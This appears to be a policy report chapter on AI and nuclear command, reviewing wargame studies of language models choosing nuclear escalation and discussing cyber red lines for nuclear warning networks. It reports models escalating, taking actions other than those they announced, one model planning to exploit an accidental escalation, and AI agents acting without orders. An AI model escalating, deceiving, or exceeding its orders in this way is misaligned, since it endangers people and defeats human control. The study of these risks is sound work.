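None of these experiments tested how trained warning officers respond to an AI that reports an incoming nuclear attack. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for governments and foundations to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions. It mentions a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command. Such exercises can reveal problems nobody had thought of, but they cannot show how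 much the AI changed people's decisions unless the organisers repeat them under controlled conditions.

A useful experiment would give some teams only an AI assessment and others the same assessment plus access to a separate radar, and would vary whether the crisis was mild or severe. It could record how often each team believed a false alarm or dismissed a real one, and how long each decision took. The rarity of alarms would be the hardest feature to reproduce, because officers may work for years without a serious one, while people who volunteer for a nuclear wargame expect one during the game. Researchers could hide the test inside routine training shifts, but only a military could arrange that, and it would probably keep the results secret.

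## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The wargame on hacked nuclear command took two years to collect decisions from 580 players, and its organisers could not put the same team through the same crisis again with one sentence changed. Researchers can do that with a language model as often as their budget allows. Since 2024, several groups have put models in charge of invented countries, or asked them to advise the leaders of real ones, and recorded how often the models chose nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) is typical of the headlines that followed. How much the results matter for nuclear command depends on whether they stem from the models or from the rules of the games.

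### How a simulated crisis works

The researcher's program sends the model a text and reads the reply. The text gives the model a role, such as head of state, and describes the forces on each side, the territory in dispute and the events so far. The model must then choose from a list of possible actions, usually giving reasons. The program works out the consequences, updates the description and sends it back for the next turn. The model has no memory of earlier turns except what the program puts in the text. Afterwards the researcher scores the record, for example by how far each side moved up a scale of increasingly violent actions.

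An invented example shows how much these choices matter. The model leads a country whose warning satellite has stopped transmitting during a border war. It can wait (0), impose a blockade (1), launch an air strike (2) or launch a nuclear strike (3), and the side with the higher number gains ground equal to the difference. Under these rules, the nuclear strike is the best move whatever the opponent does. If the researcher subtracts ten points for any nuclear strike, to represent retaliation, the air strike becomes the best move. In both versions, the choices of a model that played only to win would reflect the scoring more than the model's attitude to nuclear war.

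The menu of options affects the results even if a player chooses at random. With these four options, such a player would launch a nuclear strike in a quarter of runs, but in only a sixth if the researcher added two more options, asking technicians why the satellite failed and telephoning the opponent. The prompt matters too, since a player told "do not lose the province" may respond differently to the same situation than one told "avoid a nuclear war".

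### Two studies from 2024

A study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started most of this work, and Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's AI research institute, published a policy brief about it. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion, and a cyberattack by one country on another. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear action.

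According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Press accounts have made the result sound stronger. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* states that all five models were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, and quotes GPT-4: "We have it! Let's use it." That line came from a raw version of GPT-4, without the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

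Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame with 107 national security experts about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI models simulate the teams. The models' choices matched the experts' fairly well overall but differed on particular actions, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. The simulated players also agreed with one another far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how a particular leader would behave.

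This game offered no nuclear options, and the larger studies that followed had no human players. There is therefore little evidence that AI systems are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons, although the introduction to the ChinaTalk discussion calls them "more trigger-happy than humans" in wargames.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed of these simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta has a much larger army.

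Each turn, the model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and chooses its actual one, which may differ. Both sides move at the same time. The program shows each side its opponent's last five moves and keeps serious deceptions visible for longer.

The menu has 30 steps, adapted from a ladder by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. They run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program gives each step a value between −95 and 1,000 but shows the models only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling is 125, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and a nuclear threat against major cities is 850. Once a model chooses a nuclear step, there is a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" moves its action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was one.

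The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which its actions reached a given level. A game against a copy of itself counts as two appearances.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
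| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The press release from King's College London used the same percentage for games in which models threatened nuclear strikes. The two measures are easy to confuse because two of the steps above "limited nuclear use" are threats, so a model could pass that level without firing anything. An accident could also raise a threat to that level. Choices at that level were less frequent when counted by turn. Out of about 650 choices in the tournament, Payne counts 28 at that level that left the opponent another turn to respond.

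The figures for all-out war include accidents as well as deliberate choices. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose it. It did so on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt states that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

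GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without deadlines. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and GPT-5.2 lost all four that it played against other models. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 won six of its eight. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the government or a winner-take-all contest. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause.

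Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. It escalated to high levels in both kinds of game and always stopped short of all-out war. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and Payne calls it "the Madman".

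Some of that may come from the prompt, which describes Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Gemini often wrote about unpredictability as an asset. Payne replies that every model played both countries and that the differences between models persisted. The strongest support for his view comes from games with the same scenario. In a crisis about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities by the end of a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

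No model ever chose any of the eight steps that concede something, even when losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made surrender harder to produce than escalation. A simpler explanation is that the rules reward escalation. The side on the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead wins the game. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a country that destroys its opponent's cities first can count as the winner. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw the territory change after every turn, and several prompts warned that backing down would be disastrous.

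The accidents have more bearing on inadvertent escalation. They occurred in 86% of games, and the opponent saw only a sudden jump. The side that had the accident could explain it in a public statement, but in one game Gemini wrote that the accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. If governments behaved the same way, the victim of an accidental intrusion might not be told that it was an accident.

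### The same models under other rules

A later experiment described in War on the Rocks failed to reproduce the escalation. Its authors had expected escalation after reading Rivera and Payne, but their two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, kept a border crisis from becoming a war. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first game. The authors gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons for the second game, and neither state carried out a demonstration. The players in these games set their own aims, whereas Payne's had a contest to win. Two games are too few to establish how often models escalate, but they show that models can get through a nuclear crisis without using the weapons.

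*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game that made the incentive to launch as strong as possible. Each model advised an invented country in the last round. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the other side could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times.

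Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every condition. Other models' launch rates varied with the language of the prompt. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which seems to have nothing to do with nuclear policy, raised Claude's rate in English from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Launching was the winning move by design, so these rates do not measure how often a model would recommend a strike in a realistic crisis. But the United States and an ally could get different advice from the same model because their officers work in different languages.

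Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, looked for tendencies in models' recommendations across many situations. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

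The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses, compared with 40% for a random player. Almost all of those choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The average rate varied widely by country, from 31% for North Korea to 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but didn't raise it significantly for the other five models.

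Many models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this most often, on 42% of the questions. Shuffling the answer options could have caused some of this variation, but an option's position on the list had only a slight effect on how often the models chose it.

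GPT-5.2 took part in all three large studies, so it gives the clearest comparison of their rules.

| Study | The model's task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a contest for territory | Reached limited nuclear use or above in 17% of appearances without a deadline and 100% with one |
| Touchent | Advise a country that wins if it launches and cannot suffer retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
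| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

These percentages measure different things, and a long game gives a model many more chances to cross a threshold than a single question does. A statement such as "GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons 64% of the time" therefore applies only to the game that produced it. Comparisons between models under the same rules are more informative, because the rules cannot be the reason one model escalated and another did not.

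### What carries over to nuclear command

Models may escalate because of the text they are trained on. The essay *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026) argues that the written record of nuclear strategy is full of threats and displays of resolve, partly because public doctrine has to signal a willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter. Novels and films may add to this, since a crisis that is settled quietly is less dramatic. But fiction could also encourage restraint. Touchent suggests that Japanese works about Hiroshima, including comics and films, might explain why reasoning in Japanese reduced launches. None of these studies tested either idea by changing a model's training data. Training text is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models that probably learned from much of the same public text behaved very differently.

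Another doubt is that models have nothing at stake. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports the sceptics' argument that models lack the aims of bodily survival that shape human thinking. Payne considers a similar explanation for the nuclear use in his games, which is that the human taboo rests partly on fear. Human players are also safe, yet some of their games have ended in disaster too. The European Leadership Network recalls that the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a nuclear exchange, and that the shock helped turn US policy against the idea of controlled nuclear escalation. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the researcher John Emery suspects that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more nuclear use because they hide the moral consequences. If he is right, some of the escalation attributed to AI would also have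 occurred with human players.

The largest gap between these games and real use is that the models play leaders instead of informing them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, though he added that models already advise human strategists. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), decision support mostly involves analysing intelligence. A model that does only this can fail without recommending anything. It might omit that a radar detected no missiles, or change "possibly hostile" to "hostile". A model that escalates readily in a game could still summarise evidence accurately, while one that never chooses a nuclear strike could write a misleading summary that leads a president towards one. The rates of nuclear use in these games therefore do not predict how dangerous decision support would be.

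The simulations are still useful for finding faults. One well-documented run can prove that a behaviour is possible, although 21 games are too few to show how common it is. Payne's results suggest that testing GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline is not enough to show that it is safely restrained, which matters because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. Repeated runs can also reveal inconsistency that a single demonstration would hide. If two officers asked a tool for possible responses a minute apart, only one of their lists might include a nuclear threat, and neither officer would know that the difference was due to chance.

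Some researchers use simulations to look for possibilities rather than to forecast. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes running a model hundreds of times through future wars over Taiwan and elsewhere to see how paths to nuclear use form. Planners could then examine a surprising path themselves. This is reasonable if they treat how often a path appears as a property of the simulation, not as the chance of a war.

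To say more about human leaders, researchers would need to run people and models through the same crisis. Comparisons on other subjects have had mixed results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists one study that found a correlation of 0.81 between how well people led teams of AI agents and how well they led human teams. Another study it lists compared models with 3,200 people and found that the models misrepresented social groups and portrayed their members as too similar. The wargame on hacked nuclear command would be a good first test because it already has human results. If models with an exploit attacked the opponent's command network about as often as the human teams did, they might be useful for testing variations that nobody has time to run with people.

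### Testing a model that informs a decision

A test of actual decision support would begin with the whole product. Jensen and colleagues note that the instructions, documents and tools around a model can change its behaviour, so results for the bare model may not apply. Testers could then write sets of sensor readings and intelligence reports, knowing which sets represent a real attack and which a false alarm. One set might combine an infrared alarm, no radar detection and newly discovered malware in a warning computer.

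Testers would first measure whether the summary kept the important facts and whether its confidence was justified. About 90% of the claims rated 90% likely should turn out to be true. Testers could then repeat each case with the reports in a different order, in another language, with a shorter deadline or with the countries' names swapped. A good summary might change when the names are swapped, because a country's doctrine and past behaviour are evidence, but it should not change when only the order of the text does.

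Hidden recommendations are harder to find, since a summary can favour an option without mentioning it. Testers could give different summaries of the same evidence to experienced officers who have not seen the originals, and ask each officer what the president should do. If officers who read one version recommended raising the alert level much more often than those who read another, the wording would be influencing their advice. The same officers could also work other cases from the original reports alone, which would show whether the tool improved their judgement or only made them faster.

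Testers would need many runs to rule out rare errors, as with the shared fault in warning software. To show with 95% confidence that a tool drops a decisive fact less than once in every 1,000 summaries, they would need about 3,000 consecutive summaries without this error, and they would have to start again if the supplier changed the model.

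## How a cyber red line could be written

Tests like these could make warning and advice more reliable once a crisis has begun. A red line is meant to work earlier, by persuading a government to keep its hackers away from systems where a mistake could be disastrous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, points out that nuclear-armed states can attack each other's ability to detect an attack and make decisions, but that "there is no agreement not to target these critical functions".

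Anyone drafting a cyber red line has to decide which systems it protects, which acts it forbids, how much evidence a government needs before declaring that someone has crossed it, how the government will respond, and whom it will tell in advance. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed protected systems but left most of the other points open.

### Four kinds of rule

*Cyber Red Lines* (Tennant, Nolan and House) describes three tests that legal scholars use to decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force. An instrument-based test asks whether the weapon has the physical characteristics of military force, which software mostly lacks. A target-based test treats any cyber operation against critical infrastructure as an armed attack. An effects-based test weighs the harm, much as the *Tallinn Manual* does. The target-based and effects-based tests can both be adapted to nuclear command.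 A red line could also depend on whether an intruder got in, or on what the intruder meant to do.

An effects rule forbids causing a particular result, such as a loss of warning data for more than five minutes. Defenders can measure the result, and planners on the other side can understand the limit. However, the rule applies only after the damage occurs, so it permits code that could cause such damage later.

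A target rule forbids attacks on a named system, however little harm they do. It needs a list of systems and a definition of attack. The rule would not cover an operation against something a listed system depends on, such as a power station, unless that was also on the list.

An access rule forbids unauthorised entry to a system, whatever the intruder does inside. Defenders don't have to judge the intruder's purpose, and the rule covers malware that spread to the system by accident. But it doesn't cover disabling the system from outside, for instance by cutting its electricity.

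An intent rule forbids operations meant to weaken nuclear retaliation. It most closely matches what governments fear, and it exempts spies and attackers with a conventional purpose. But defenders cannot observe an operation's purpose and have to infer it.

### Three intrusions into one network

Suppose a country receives infrared warning data from its satellites at a remote ground station. A commercial company's routers carry the data to the capital, along with tracking data that the country uses to defend against conventional missiles. A rival state breaks into the routers three times.

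The first time, the rival's intelligence service copies traffic for eight months to check that nobody is preparing a nuclear strike. The second time, its military plants code that can shut down the routers on command, and plans to use the code only against missile defences in a conventional war. The third time, after both sides have fired conventional missiles in a crisis, the rival shuts down the routers for nine minutes so that its missiles can get through. This also cuts off the infrared warning data, but the defender's radars keep working.

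| Rule | Spying | Dormant code | Nine-minute outage | False positives | Loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects: warning data lost for over five minutes | Not crossed | Not crossed until someone uses the code | Crossed | A technical fault that looks like hacking | Repeated four-minute outages; code kept ready for war |
| Target: any attack on the network | Not crossed, if spying is not an attack | Unclear | Crossed | An attack that harms only conventional traffic | Power supplies and suppliers missing from the list |
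| Access: any unauthorised entry | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Spies, criminals and stray malware | Disruption from outside the network |
| Intent: meant to weaken nuclear retaliation | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | A spy or conventional attacker whose purpose the defender misjudges | Any intruder can claim a conventional purpose |

The answers for the intent rule assume that the defender knows what the rival was thinking, but in practice its analysts would have to guess. In the earlier example of malware in a command network, the chance that the rival was planning disruption, given the same program, was 6% in peacetime and 56% in a crisis. If a rule forbade planning to disrupt the network, and the defender had to judge such a plan "more likely than not" before treating the rule as broken, the program would cross the line only in the crisis, even though nobody had changed it.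 The people who planted it in peacetime could not have known when it would become a reason for war.

The access rule can be applied consistently, but it covers too many intrusions. Suppose defenders find 50 intrusions in ten years. Criminals or stray malware account for 35, spies for 12, and preparations for disruption for three. All 50 cross the line, though 94% have nothing to do with disruption. A government that threatened force over every one would have to back down nearly every time. The rule would work much better if a violation only required the two governments to talk.

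The effects rule covers the outage, but its five-minute limit is arbitrary. Five minutes is about a sixth of the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States, so even a shorter outage could matter a great deal. A longer one might not matter while the radars still work. The rule would fit the danger better if it added "when no other sensor covers the gap", but an attacker would then need to know about the defender's backups to follow it.

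A combination of rules works better than any single rule. A ban on access suits a network that only nuclear forces use, because nobody has a conventional military reason to be inside it. On shared routers, a ban on disruption and on code designed to cause it would cover the two more dangerous kinds of intrusion while still allowing spying.

### Naming the attacks that deserve a response

Gilles Paché, a French professor of supply chain management who also writes on military subjects, wants nuclear-armed democracies to name two categories of cyberattack that could bring a military response. In Global Security Review's *Hacking the Apocalypse*, he defines the first as attacks that cause massive harm to civilians or to critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water supplies. The second consists of intrusions into military command systems that aim to degrade a country's ability to make decisions,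 even if they destroy nothing. This category might cover the dormant code and the outage, since blinding missile defences also deprives commanders of information, but it depends on intent, which the rival could deny.

Paché's second category includes all military command systems, so breaking into an army's supply headquarters might count. He would leave nuclear weapons out of the declaration to give leaders flexibility while still warning adversaries. He also thinks a nuclear response would require absolute certainty about who was responsible, which investigators can rarely offer. He accepts that opponents might see the declaration as a threat and build up their arsenals. He calls for "rigorous deconfliction mechanisms" but doesn't describe any.

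A think tank's guide for operators and officials, Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), is more detailed. It lists seven "red flags" that make an operation below the level of armed conflict irresponsible and deserving of a firm response:

- physical harm, injury or death
- widespread psychological harm
- intervention in domestic politics
- physical disruption or destruction
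- prepositioning to disrupt civilian services
- preparation of the military battleground
- lack or loss of control over an operation

The flag for battleground preparation specifically mentions nuclear command. It applies to anyone who disrupts such a system or prepositions the means to do so, so it would cover the dormant code and the outage, whatever their conventional purpose. Interface suggests treating a built-in ability to wipe a network, or a modular design that makes one easy to add, as evidence of aggressive intent. The modular design is weaker evidence, because a tool built for spying could have it too.

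The flags came out of 34 interviews, a survey with 29 respondents and a workshop. Most of this work drew on a transatlantic network of specialists and paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns, so planners in Beijing may not share the group's view of what is irresponsible. The flags also apply only below the threshold of armed conflict, but the conventional motive for attacking a shared system is strongest in a war. One suggested response could backfire. Interface thinks a state may sometimes disable computers that hold disruptive malware before anyone uses it. If those computers belonged to a military command that also handled nuclear forces, the state's own action would raise the battleground flag.

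### Restraint, retaliation and resilience

Acton would start with restraint that each state practises alone. Before approving a risky operation, officials would consult both its proponents and analysts who specialise in foreign leaders. The president or prime minister would decide on any interference with another state's nuclear forces or command, and planners would have to offer at least one option that avoided such interference. No state would need to trust its opponent or reveal secrets. But the procedure works only if planners recognise a shared system. If the rival in the example did not know that the routers carried nuclear warning data, its plan for the outage might never reach the head of government.

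Acton also suggests that states agree not to launch cyber operations of any kind against each other's nuclear forces or command systems, which would forbid spying as well. He concedes that nobody could verify such an agreement in the traditional sense, but thinks it might be enforceable because a state that cheated would risk detection and a response in kind. This depends on how often defenders find intruders. Suppose an intruder gains *V* if it goes undetected and loses *C* if it is detected, and defenders detect a fraction *d* of intrusions. The intruder then expects to lose by cheating only if *dC* is greater than (1 − *d*)*V*. If defenders find one intrusion in ten, the loss from detection must be more than nine times the gain from success, but if they find half, it only has to be greater than the gain.

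Acton cites as a precedent the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. US counterintelligence officials judged in 2018 that Chinese cyber activity had declined and was mostly aimed at defence contractors and technology and communications firms. This suggests that an unverifiable promise can change behaviour. However, the theft of launch procedures might never be discovered, whereas a stolen design may eventually turn up in a competitor's product.

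Kayla Matteucci, writing for a research institute that works for the US government, disagrees about retaliation. In *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict* (2021), she warns that retaliating against an enemy's nuclear command could be dangerously destabilising and should not become normal. If she is right, Acton's agreement would rely on the act it was meant to prevent. States could punish violations with sanctions or expulsions instead, but these might not outweigh the value of secret access to an opponent's nuclear command.

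Matteucci mainly argues that deterrence protects nuclear command poorly in peacetime. Governments struggle to devise a punishment that is both proportionate and frightening enough, and to describe what they are protecting without revealing secrets or limiting their own options. Intruders may also expect to escape detection or blame. She recommends that designers assume intruders will get in, concentrate on keeping a "thin line" of the most vital systems working, and use long-serving red teams, whose members play the attacker, to look for weaknesses.

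She bases this on interviews, official documents and past incidents. Nobody can count the intrusions that a threat prevented, so her case is plausible but unproven. She accepts that the 2018 review might deter openly hostile attacks. Her advice would also make a red line easier to write. If the thin line kept working, a nine-minute outage on a shared router would be much less alarming, and the government could reserve its most serious threats for attacks on the thin line.

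### Options from the Chinese and American study

The most careful work on wording comes from a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, considered a promise not to enter "core" nuclear command systems and suggested three ways to identify them:

- Both states could agree on a general description that might include command posts, warning satellites and radars, weapons, the links between them, and their power supplies.
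- Each state could give the other a list of its own protected systems. A state that kept some systems off the list would have to accept that the other might enter them by mistake.
- Neither state would identify its systems in advance. A state that found an intruder in a core system would notify the suspected owner, which would have to withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.

A general description of the protected systems reveals the least, but if it includes power supplies, it could put much of the civilian grid off limits. In the example, a list would have warned the rival about the routers. Notification would suit the spying and the dormant code, but a nine-minute outage would be over before anyone replied. Notification also tells the intruder that the defender has found the intrusion and which part of the network matters, and the intruder could remove one program and leave another.

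Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises. They also thought China was unlikely to conduct cyber operations against US nuclear command, because they doubted it could do so as effectively as the United States could against China. China would therefore have given up less under a mutual promise. The exposure of Volt Typhoon two years later made claims of Chinese weakness less convincing, although most of its known targets were civilian. American participants largely considered the promises inadvisable or impractical. They feared the United States would lose a way to limit Chinese escalation, and they doubted China would keep its word.

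Perkovich and colleagues also offer smaller steps. One is a declaration that only the leaders who can authorise nuclear use may authorise an attack, including a cyberattack, on nuclear command in a conflict. Another is a private acknowledgement by both sides that interference with nuclear command would be a grave threat. Neither step requires defining every protected system, but the first, like Acton's approval procedure, depends on planners recognising that a target is part of nuclear command.

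A promise about satellites might be easier to negotiate than one about the whole command system, because the parties wouldn't have to define where nuclear command begins and ends. In *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, Cleobury and Mennesson (2025) argue for a commitment not to target satellites used for nuclear command. But the rival in the worked example never interfered with a satellite, so the promise would also need to cover ground stations and data links. Perkovich and colleagues suggest that a narrower version could ban spoofing but allow jamming. Jamming leaves a gap that operators may notice, while spoofed data could show them an attack that isn't happening. This version would still allow the rival to jam the warning data for nine minutes.

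NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposed that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with nuclear weapons and related systems, including command and warning. A treaty to that effect looks unlikely soon. According to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons expired in February 2026 and talks on a successor had not begun. A United Nations working group on cyber norms finished in 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, is to continue its work. RUSI's *UN Norms* argues, however, that the talks now need new ideas. Parallel declarations by individual governments seem more realistic.

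### Clarity and ambiguity

The best argument for clarity is that planners can only avoid what they know about. The rival in the example might not have wanted to interfere with nuclear warning, and could have chosen another target if it had been told about the shared routers. Paché adds that adversaries who think cyberattacks have no consequences for them will keep attacking vital infrastructure. Tennant and colleagues note that red lines can also fill gaps where international law is unsettled.

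But an exact limit encourages a rival to operate just below it. If the limit were a five-minute outage, the rival could cause a four-minute outage every month and learn each time how the defender reacts. The defender could declare that it counts repeated outages together, as NATO does with cyberattacks, but then the rival would no longer know which outage would cross the line.

A list of protected systems also shows hackers which of thousands of routers are worth attacking. A government could hide the important systems by adding unimportant ones to the list. However, an opponent that attacked an unimportant system and met no response might conclude that the government would not respond to attacks on the others either.

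A public threat can become a commitment trap, in which a government feels obliged to carry out a threat it made only to deter. Suppose the defender has promised to use force if anyone shuts down its warning routers, and learns an hour after the outage that the target was its conventional defences. It may want to hold back but feel bound by the promise because its allies and voters have heard it. Tennant and colleagues cite research suggesting that the United States could lose credibility if it seems to let an opponent cross a red line unpunished. They also mention that telling an opponent what not to do can provoke it.

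A government can avoid some of these problems by being clear about what the line covers and vague about how it would respond. It could publish the kinds of system and act that it has in mind and share details privately with an opponent, which helps to prevent accidents. Leaving its response open gives it room to back down. Opponents may still probe, but they will not know how the government will respond.

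Even a clear line would probably restrain opponents more in a mild crisis than in a war, as mutual vulnerability did in the wargame on hacked nuclear command. However, the game did not test a written rule.

### Attribution, companies and AI agents

To enforce a red line, a government must establish who carried out the intrusion and, under many rules, why. If it is 95% sure of the culprit and 90% sure of the purpose, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is about 86%. The judgements are often not independent, because investigators who suspect a hostile state may also assume the worst about its purpose.

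States can make attribution harder by working through criminals or contractors. Tennant and colleagues explain that international courts have used two standards for when a state is responsible for such groups. The International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operation, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which involves taking part in planning and supervision. A red line that adopts the stricter "effective control" standard lets a state benefit from hackers it supervises loosely.

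Perkovich and colleagues suggest a broader duty. China and the United States would each try to control third parties that act under its direction, operate from its territory, use capabilities it developed, or belong to allies over which it has a lot of influence. American participants were keen on this, but Chinese participants doubted it was feasible at the time. Controlling third parties that use a government's capabilities would be especially demanding, because the government would have to worry about criminals reusing its leaked hacking tools.

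Commercial operators may be the first to see an intrusion, because about 90% of US critical infrastructure is private, according to Tennant and colleagues. The company that runs the routers in the example might not know that they carry nuclear warning data, and would then have no reason to treat a nine-minute outage as urgent. The government could require it to keep detailed records and report every outage at once, but singling out certain routers would reveal their importance. US law forbids companies to break into other people's computers in response to an intrusion, which reduces the risk that the other side will mistake private retaliation for an act of the state.

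None of these rules works well for AI agents that act without orders, as several did in 2026. An intent rule would excuse the state however much damage its agent did, while an access rule with a military response could start a conflict over a software fault. Perkovich and colleagues propose that senior leaders accept accountability for attacks by cyber operators under their control, even attacks they did not expressly authorise. They were writing about people, but the principle could also apply to software. It would stop a government from using the lack of orders as an excuse. Under its flag for loss of control, Interface also treats poor supervision as irresponsible in itself, and mentions operators who use AI-written code without reviewing it properly.

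Neither proposal deals well with a private company's agent that no government directed. In that case, the company's home government could do more good by stopping the agent, handing over its records and helping with repairs. The victim would not know at first whether it faced an agent, a spy or an attack, so it would need to ask before threatening anyone.

A duty to answer is also easier to verify than a simple ban on intrusions. No state can prove that it is absent from every network its opponent cares about, but after a notification, the victim can check whether suspicious traffic stops and whether the code is where the other side says it is.

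### Consultation, force and nuclear use

People mean different things by a red line. Tennant and colleagues define it as the point at which most states would accept force in response as lawful, and deliberately set it high. They leave ordinary espionage out of their analysis. Interface's flags have a much lower threshold, and the 2018 American review concerned nuclear use. A government that calls all three red lines may have to choose between ignoring a minor breach and threatening a war over it.

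The threshold given earlier for responding to a suspected attack, *k*/(*k* + 1), shows why these lines should differ. *k* is the harm of acting wrongly divided by the harm of wrongly failing to act. A mistaken phone call does little damage, so *k* might be one-tenth, and the government should call when the probability of a real breach passes about 9%. If *k* is nine for a use of force, the threshold is 90%, and the 86% in the attribution example would not be enough. If *k* is 999 for a nuclear strike, the threshold is 99.9%.

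These values of *k* are invented, and a government afraid of losing its deterrent would choose lower ones. But investigators are very unlikely to reach 99.9% certainty about a cyber operation during a crisis, which is a good reason not to treat an intrusion alone as grounds for using nuclear weapons.

A consultation line has a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. They could do so without first deciding whether it was an attack.

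### A sample text

Two governments could each adopt a declaration along these lines:

A cyber red line could be written as an agreement between two governments that applies in peace, crisis and war. Each government would stay out of computer networks that serve only the other's nuclear forces, warning or command. In networks that also serve conventional forces or civilians, neither would disrupt or alter nuclear warning data or nuclear orders, or plant code designed to do so. A government that suspected a breach would notify the other privately, and the other would reply within two hours, stop any operation of its own and preserve the records. Each government would be responsible for people and software under its direction, even if they exceeded their orders, and would act against others who operated from its territory. Deliberate disruption, or a refusal to withdraw after notification, would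 count as a grave threat to security, and the victim could take lawful and proportionate measures in response. Neither government would use nuclear weapons in response to a cyber operation alone.

In the worked example, this text would allow the spying, because the routers are shared. It would forbid the dormant code and require the rival to withdraw once notified. The outage would also be a breach, even though the rival was aiming at conventional defences. However, the victim could respond only in proportion.

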